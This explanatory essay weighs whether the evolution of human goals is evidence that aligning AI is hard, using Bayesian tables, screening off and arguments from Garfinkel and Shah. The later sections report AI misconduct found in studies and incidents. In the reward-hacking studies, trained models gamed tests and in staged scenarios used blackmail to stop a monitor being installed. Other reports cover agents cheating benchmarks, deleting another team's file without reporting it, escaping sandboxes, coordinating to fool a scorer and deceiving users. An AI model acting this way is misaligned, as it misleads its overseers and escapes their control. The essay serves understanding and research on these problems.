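| Aligning AI is hard | 30% | 0.95 | 40.4% |
| Manageable, because training passes on its objective | 35% | 0.25 | 12.4% |
| Manageable, because developers can correct the result | 35% | 0.95 | 47.2% |

The human case lowers the probability that training works by itself and divides the lost probability among the other views in proportion to their prior probabilities. The second kind of optimism, which relies on correction, therefore gains 12 points, and pessimism gains 10. A reader whose optimism rested entirely on correction would consider human divergence equally likely under optimism and pessimism, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 30%.

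The next table varies the chance of human divergence if aligning AI is manageable, and keeps the chance if it is hard at 0.95.

| Chance of human divergence if aligning AI is manageable | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 10% | Starting from 30% | Starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 10.5% | 31% | 71% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 15% | 40% | 79% |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 26% | 58% | 88% |
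| 0.1 | 9.5 | 51% | 80% | 96% |

Changing 0.95 to 0.99 makes little difference. No probability exceeds 1, so if the other probability is 0.6, the ratio can't exceed 1.67 and a 30% estimate can't rise above 42%. The bottom row gives big changes, but only for someone who believes that if AI is manageable, people should almost certainly have evolved to want to spread their genes. That is hard to believe about any animal whose ancestors didn't know about genes. As with the Beta update on a rate of divergence, the answer depends heavily on what the reader believed beforehand.

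### If people had cared only about their genes

If seeing divergence raises an estimate of risk, then seeing its absence would have had to lower it. With the same inputs, the probability that people would pursue nothing but fitness is 0.05 on the hard view and 0.4 on its rival. Seeing that outcome would have lowered the estimate from 30% to 0.015/0.295, or about 5%. On these inputs, anyone who moves from 30% to 40% because of the human case must also accept that the opposite outcome would have moved their estimate much further down.

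Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubts that it would have been reassuring to discover that people care only about their genes. Selection repeatedly updates genes according to the behaviour they produce, and machine learning does the same to a network's weights. If selection had tended to make people who cared only about preserving their genes, we would expect, by analogy, that machine learning would make AIs that care only about preserving their weights. That would be really worrying, because such an AI would have an obvious reason to resist correction. Garfinkel concludes that if this would have been the more alarming discovery, it seems backward to use the actual discovery, that people care about other things, to alarm people.

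He warned that this argument felt a little sophistic to him and that he wasn't sure he endorsed it. The weak point is probably how it matches evolution to training. Genes correspond to weights, but fitness corresponds to the training objective, so people who wanted fitness would correspond to AIs that wanted to do well by their training objective. Whether that is alarming depends on what such an AI would want. If it wanted a high score for its own sake, it might seize the reward button, as in the scenario that Turner argues against. If it wanted whatever the developers intended when they chose the score, it would be what they hoped for. Natural selection had no intentions, so the case of evolution can't distinguish these two possibilities.

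Garfinkel's test therefore shows that 5% is too low an estimate of risk for the opposite outcome, in which people evolved to pursue fitness, but not that the human case should lower anyone's estimate. The opposite outcome would have been evidence that training can pass on an objective, but not that developers can write an objective that is safe to pass on. Since that outcome should have lowered the estimate by less, the actual outcome should raise it by less.

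Garfinkel also thinks people look at too narrow a part of human psychology. Genes that led their carriers to avoid setting themselves on fire were more likely to persist, and people do want to avoid it. By analogy, training that favours weights that lead to non-violent behaviour might produce an AI that cares about avoiding violence.

His main example is killing. People who committed random acts of violence presumably often failed to pass on their genes, because others killed them or drove them out. Yet many of our ancestors had occasion for violence, and by high-end estimates the average ancestor killed about a quarter of a person. As a result, most people find it very hard to bring themselves to murder and will often give up a lot to avoid it.

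Garfinkel sees three faults in the human aversion to murder. It is not strong enough to prevent murder when the incentives are large. It varies at random, and a small minority of people hardly have it. It also weakens as the method of killing gets further from those our ancestors had, so people find it easier to kill with a drone strike than with a rock. These faults might simply reflect that selection often rewarded killing, and did so in a limited range of situations. Garfinkel gives the human record a B− as evidence about training an AI not to murder people, and calls it medium-reassuring. He would have been more worried if the aversion had not carried over to modern weapons at all, or if people avoided murder only out of self-interest. He would have been happier if nobody were ever willing to kill for strange abstract goals.

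Garfinkel's point can go into the same calculation. Suppose a strong but imperfect aversion to killing had a probability of 0.4 if aligning AI is hard and 0.6 if it is manageable. If, on each view, this aversion is independent of people's lack of a desire for fitness, the two likelihood ratios multiply to 1.58 × 0.67, or about 1.06, and the estimate goes from 30% to 31%. The inputs are guesses, but they show how much the estimate depends on which fact about people a writer picks. Garfinkel still thinks human history leaves a lot of room for worry, because what people ended up caring about looks so random that it might be hard to predict what an AI will care about.

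### What the general argument already contains

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that the actual worry is underdetermination, which he can explain without referring to evolution. For example, developers might train an AI to answer truthfully on questions where they know the answer. They could get a truthful AI, or one that tells the truth when they can check and lies the rest of the time in order to make paperclips.

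This view resolves Garfinkel's puzzle. In the ancestral environment, creatures that maximized their reproductive fitness would have done well, and so would creatures that wanted to fill the universe with their DNA or to have as much sex as possible with fertile partners. Selection could have produced any of these, but it produced creatures that don't maximize anything much. Neither maximizers nor non-maximizers would have been good news, because the problem is that so many different outcomes were possible.

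Shah thinks that once a person accepts this argument, the evolution example hardly matters. It might still help in arguing with someone who expects the simplest goal that fits the training to be the one the developers wanted. Otherwise he doubts it is much evidence of anything, mainly because people are trying to solve the alignment problem and evolution wasn't. He finds the human aversion to killing only a tiny bit reassuring, since AIs will not face the situations our ancestors faced or have the same senses. He would rather put Garfinkel's questions to language models, because researchers know far more about what a model saw in training than about life on the savanna, and can give it whatever "ancestral environment" they like by training it further.

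The relation Shah describes is called screening off. The colleague's wet umbrella was evidence of rain, so it was also evidence that the afternoon's cricket match would be cancelled. Someone who has seen the rain learns nothing more about the match from the umbrella. In symbols, M screens off E from H if P(H | M, E) = P(H | M). Here E is the human case, H is the claim that aligning AI is hard, and M is the general argument that training leaves goals largely undetermined.

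Suppose a reader thinks M is 50% likely, and that aligning AI has a 50% chance of being hard if M is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The reader's overall estimate that alignment is hard is then 30%. Suppose also that human divergence was 95% likely if M is true and 40% likely if it is false. Learning about the human case then raises the reader's probability for M to 70% and the overall estimate to 38%. A second reader, already certain of M from studying neural networks, starts at 50% and stays there whether or not human goals diverged. A third, who is 95% sure of M, goes from 48% to 49%.

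The human case is therefore most useful to people who haven't thought much about the general argument. This may explain some of the frustration in the debate. After his dispute with Pope, Mowshowitz suspected that Pope had already learned from other sources whatever he could learn from evolution, and so was confused that people kept citing it. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* described evolution much as Shah did, as a piece of evidence for the general argument, perhaps the central one, and not an argument in itself.

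The human case could still add evidence beyond M in two ways. First, an argument on paper may contain a mistake nobody has noticed, and a real example gives some protection against that. Second, the human case might be evidence about which goals a learning process favours, which M leaves open. But a reader would need some reason to think that natural selection and gradient descent favour the same sorts of goal.

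### One observation, counted once

A reader who finds all three readings persuasive may count the same case three times. They might raise their estimate of risk once because the human case refutes the belief that training always works, again because it is a sample of one from the class of optimizers, and again because it illustrates a mechanism present in AI training. If each step multiplied the odds by 1.58, an estimate of 30% would rise to 63%.

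The correct answer is still 40%. The reader learned one fact, that people have goals other than fitness, and is now certain of it. The reader therefore gives it a probability of 1 on every remaining view, so hearing it again, even from a different source, has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the estimate.

The three readings contribute to one calculation, in which the reader multiplies the probability of each view by the probability of human divergence under that view. The possibility reading only rules out the view that outer optimization always passes on its objective, on which human divergence had a probability of zero. The likelihood reading applies the same multiplication to views under which divergence had a probability between zero and one. The mechanism reading helps to decide what those probabilities should be. For example, someone who becomes convinced that a small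 genome explains human desires, and that AI training has no such bottleneck, should raise the 0.6 towards 0.95, which makes the update smaller.

The same mistake can arise with examples. Writers often list contraception, artificial sweeteners and computer games, and each sounds like new support, but only the first example moves the estimate much. Anyone who knows that people want sex and sweetness for their own sake, and that they are good at chemistry, would expect both contraception and sweeteners whichever view about AI is right.

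CoinRun involved a different process and a different outcome, so we can multiply its likelihood ratio by that of the human case if the two observations are independent once we know which view is right. Readers who think underdetermination produced both should give the second less weight, because the two are then not fully independent.

### Tests on AI itself

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also uses wars to show how direct evidence can override a broad comparison. Casualties in past wars are a reasonable guide to a war that hasn't begun, but it would be absurd to conclude from them that the war between Russia and Ukraine must have had fewer than a million. Almost any direct evidence about that war outweighs the average of other wars. Suppose the average puts the odds at 19 to 1 against more than a million casualties, and hospital and burial records are 1,000 times as likely if there were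 more than a million as if there were fewer. The odds become 1,000 to 19, or about 53 to 1, in favor of more than a million. Someone who began with even odds would end at 1,000 to 1, and either way the conclusion would be practically certain.

The post says that evolution may have been a reasonable part of a best guess about AI in 2005, but that researchers now have much more direct evidence of how trained systems behave outside their training conditions. Even if this evidence is poor, it is far better than the analogy. A likelihood ratio of 1.58 from the human case always changes the odds by the same factor, but its effect on the estimate shrinks as the direct evidence gets stronger:

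| Direct evidence | Estimate without the human case | Estimate with it | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 40% | 10 |
| 5 to 1 that aligning AI is manageable | 8% | 12% | 4 |
| 20 to 1 that it is manageable | 2% | 3% | 1 |
| 5 to 1 that it is hard | 68% | 77% | 9 |
| 20 to 1 that it is hard | 90% | 93% | 4 |

How far the evolution of human goals should move an estimate of AI risk depends on how strong the direct evidence about AI is. In late 2026, much of that evidence concerns reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning went on to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, including pretending to share their developers' aims and sabotaging safety research. Changing the instructions the models saw during training largely prevented this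 misbehavior.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B. They made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. The instructions hinted at these tricks. After training, the models cheated nearly 100% of the time.

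The researchers then gave the models situations unrelated to passing programming tests. In one, a model learns that its company is about to install a monitoring system that can detect misaligned AI, and it has information it could use for blackmail to stop the installation. In another, a model working as a trading assistant will gain influence if one more human colleague is caught breaking the rules, and it can invent the offence. On a combined score of ten measures, where higher is worse, the five models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly above models trained on a version of the problems without the loopholes.

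Another set of models had the same problems, loopholes and reward, but their instructions added that passing the tests was their only goal and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. These models also cheated, but they scored about the same on misalignment as models that never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that models learn to associate cheating with bad behaviour in general from the text they read early in training, so learning to cheat makes them behave badly in other ways too, unless the instructions present cheating as acceptable.

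They also tried to produce the same protection in advance. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find weak spots. In interviews, the model then described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. After the same reinforcement learning, however, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than any of the models that had received no such documents. The model's stated views did not predict how its training would generalize, which is a reason to be cautious about testing for goals by interviewing a model.

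This result partly supports both sides. A narrow reward for cheating led to a willingness to blackmail, so goals do spread beyond what training scored. But a couple of sentences in the instructions changed the outcome, and nobody could have predicted that from evolution, because our ancestors, unlike the model, had not learned from text before selection began to act on them. The finding is also less settled than the case of human goals. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the Anthropic study with other open models and found no measurable benefit from the changed instructions. Models told to go ahead and hack had the highest misalignment on average, though the researchers agreed with a reader that the low rates and wide error bars make this hard to interpret.

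The second example compares 20 models on the same tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each model's agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Each scenario is an ordinary job that an agent could finish dishonestly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

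| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated in more than half its runs and the best in 1 run in 125, a nearly 80-fold difference. Gradient descent produced all of the models, so the comparison with evolution gives the same forecast for each. The difference must come from details of training that the comparison leaves out. Anthropic's newer Opus also cheats much less than its older one, though Faisal's margin of error for Opus 5.5 is wide, from 1.2% to 7.8%.

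These figures do not measure how often a model's inner goals diverge from its training objective. If training rewarded a model for passing checks by any means, a model that cheats is doing what it was trained to do, and the fault lies with the objective. A low figure could also come from a model that recognizes the test and behaves well only while it is being tested.

A single figure per model also leaves out how much the rate depends on circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents heard that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and no teammate had submitted anything yet, 33% cheated. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of those that saw it copied it. In networks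 of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In some of the experiments Vaid changed only the label on the cheat, so the label must have caused the difference, whereas researchers can't run this kind of experiment on human history.

Some of the people who made the evolution argument famous now rely on direct evidence as well. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists cases of AI agents trying to cheat. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a set of tasks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the UK institute's tests of what models can do. These findings show that developers don't yet reliably get the behaviour they intend, and they are much stronger evidence on that question than the human case.

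### When an AI could get away with it

A defender of the evolution argument can reply that all these systems were weaker than the people testing them. An AI that can't win a confrontation with its developers has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, and the worry is what it will do once it can safely defy them. Soares makes this point with his example of a would-be dictator in a town where the people can still beat him up. In the exchange between Mowshowitz and Pope, one participant said that more capable systems had so far been easier to work with in almost every way, and that methods developed for weaker models usually worked better on stronger ones. Another answered that this would stop being true if a system were only pretending to cooperate.

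The reply was stronger when AI systems could do little harm outside a chat window. According to Faisal, in July 2026 OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of an environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's teams had noticed agents breaking out of test environments as early as May. Agents that go this far for a score are probably the nearest thing yet to the creature in Garfinkel's test, which cares about the criterion itself, and their behavior was not reassuring.

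Other incidents involved systems that understood less about what they were doing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to outside companies' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, although most of those transcripts presumably gave the model no opportunity to gain such access.

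So present AI systems can already act against their developers' wishes in the real world, and people can watch them do it, but the systems can't yet reliably avoid being caught or shut down. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone. In 5 of them, the agent took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the record in any of the 25 cases, so routine checks could have caught them all. These agents also appear to be well short of showing that they can set up a copy of themselves that would survive a determined effort to shut it down.

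This leaves a smaller gap in the direct evidence than before. Researchers can shrink it further by offering models opportunities that look safe to take, as Jose and Stastny did with the monitoring system and the blackmail material. The method gets less reliable as models get better at telling staged opportunities from real ones, and the systems that could safely defy their developers would probably be the best at telling them apart.

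The evolution of human goals seems to provide little evidence about whether an AI that behaves well under supervision would stop once it could get away with it, because our ancestors had no supervisors to deceive. Suppose a reader thinks it 20% likely that the AI would stop. If human goals were 1.58 times as likely to diverge from what natural selection favored if the AI would stop as if it would not, the estimate would rise to 28%. But the ratio is probably close to 1, since people would have come to like sugar and sex either way, so the estimate stays near 20%.
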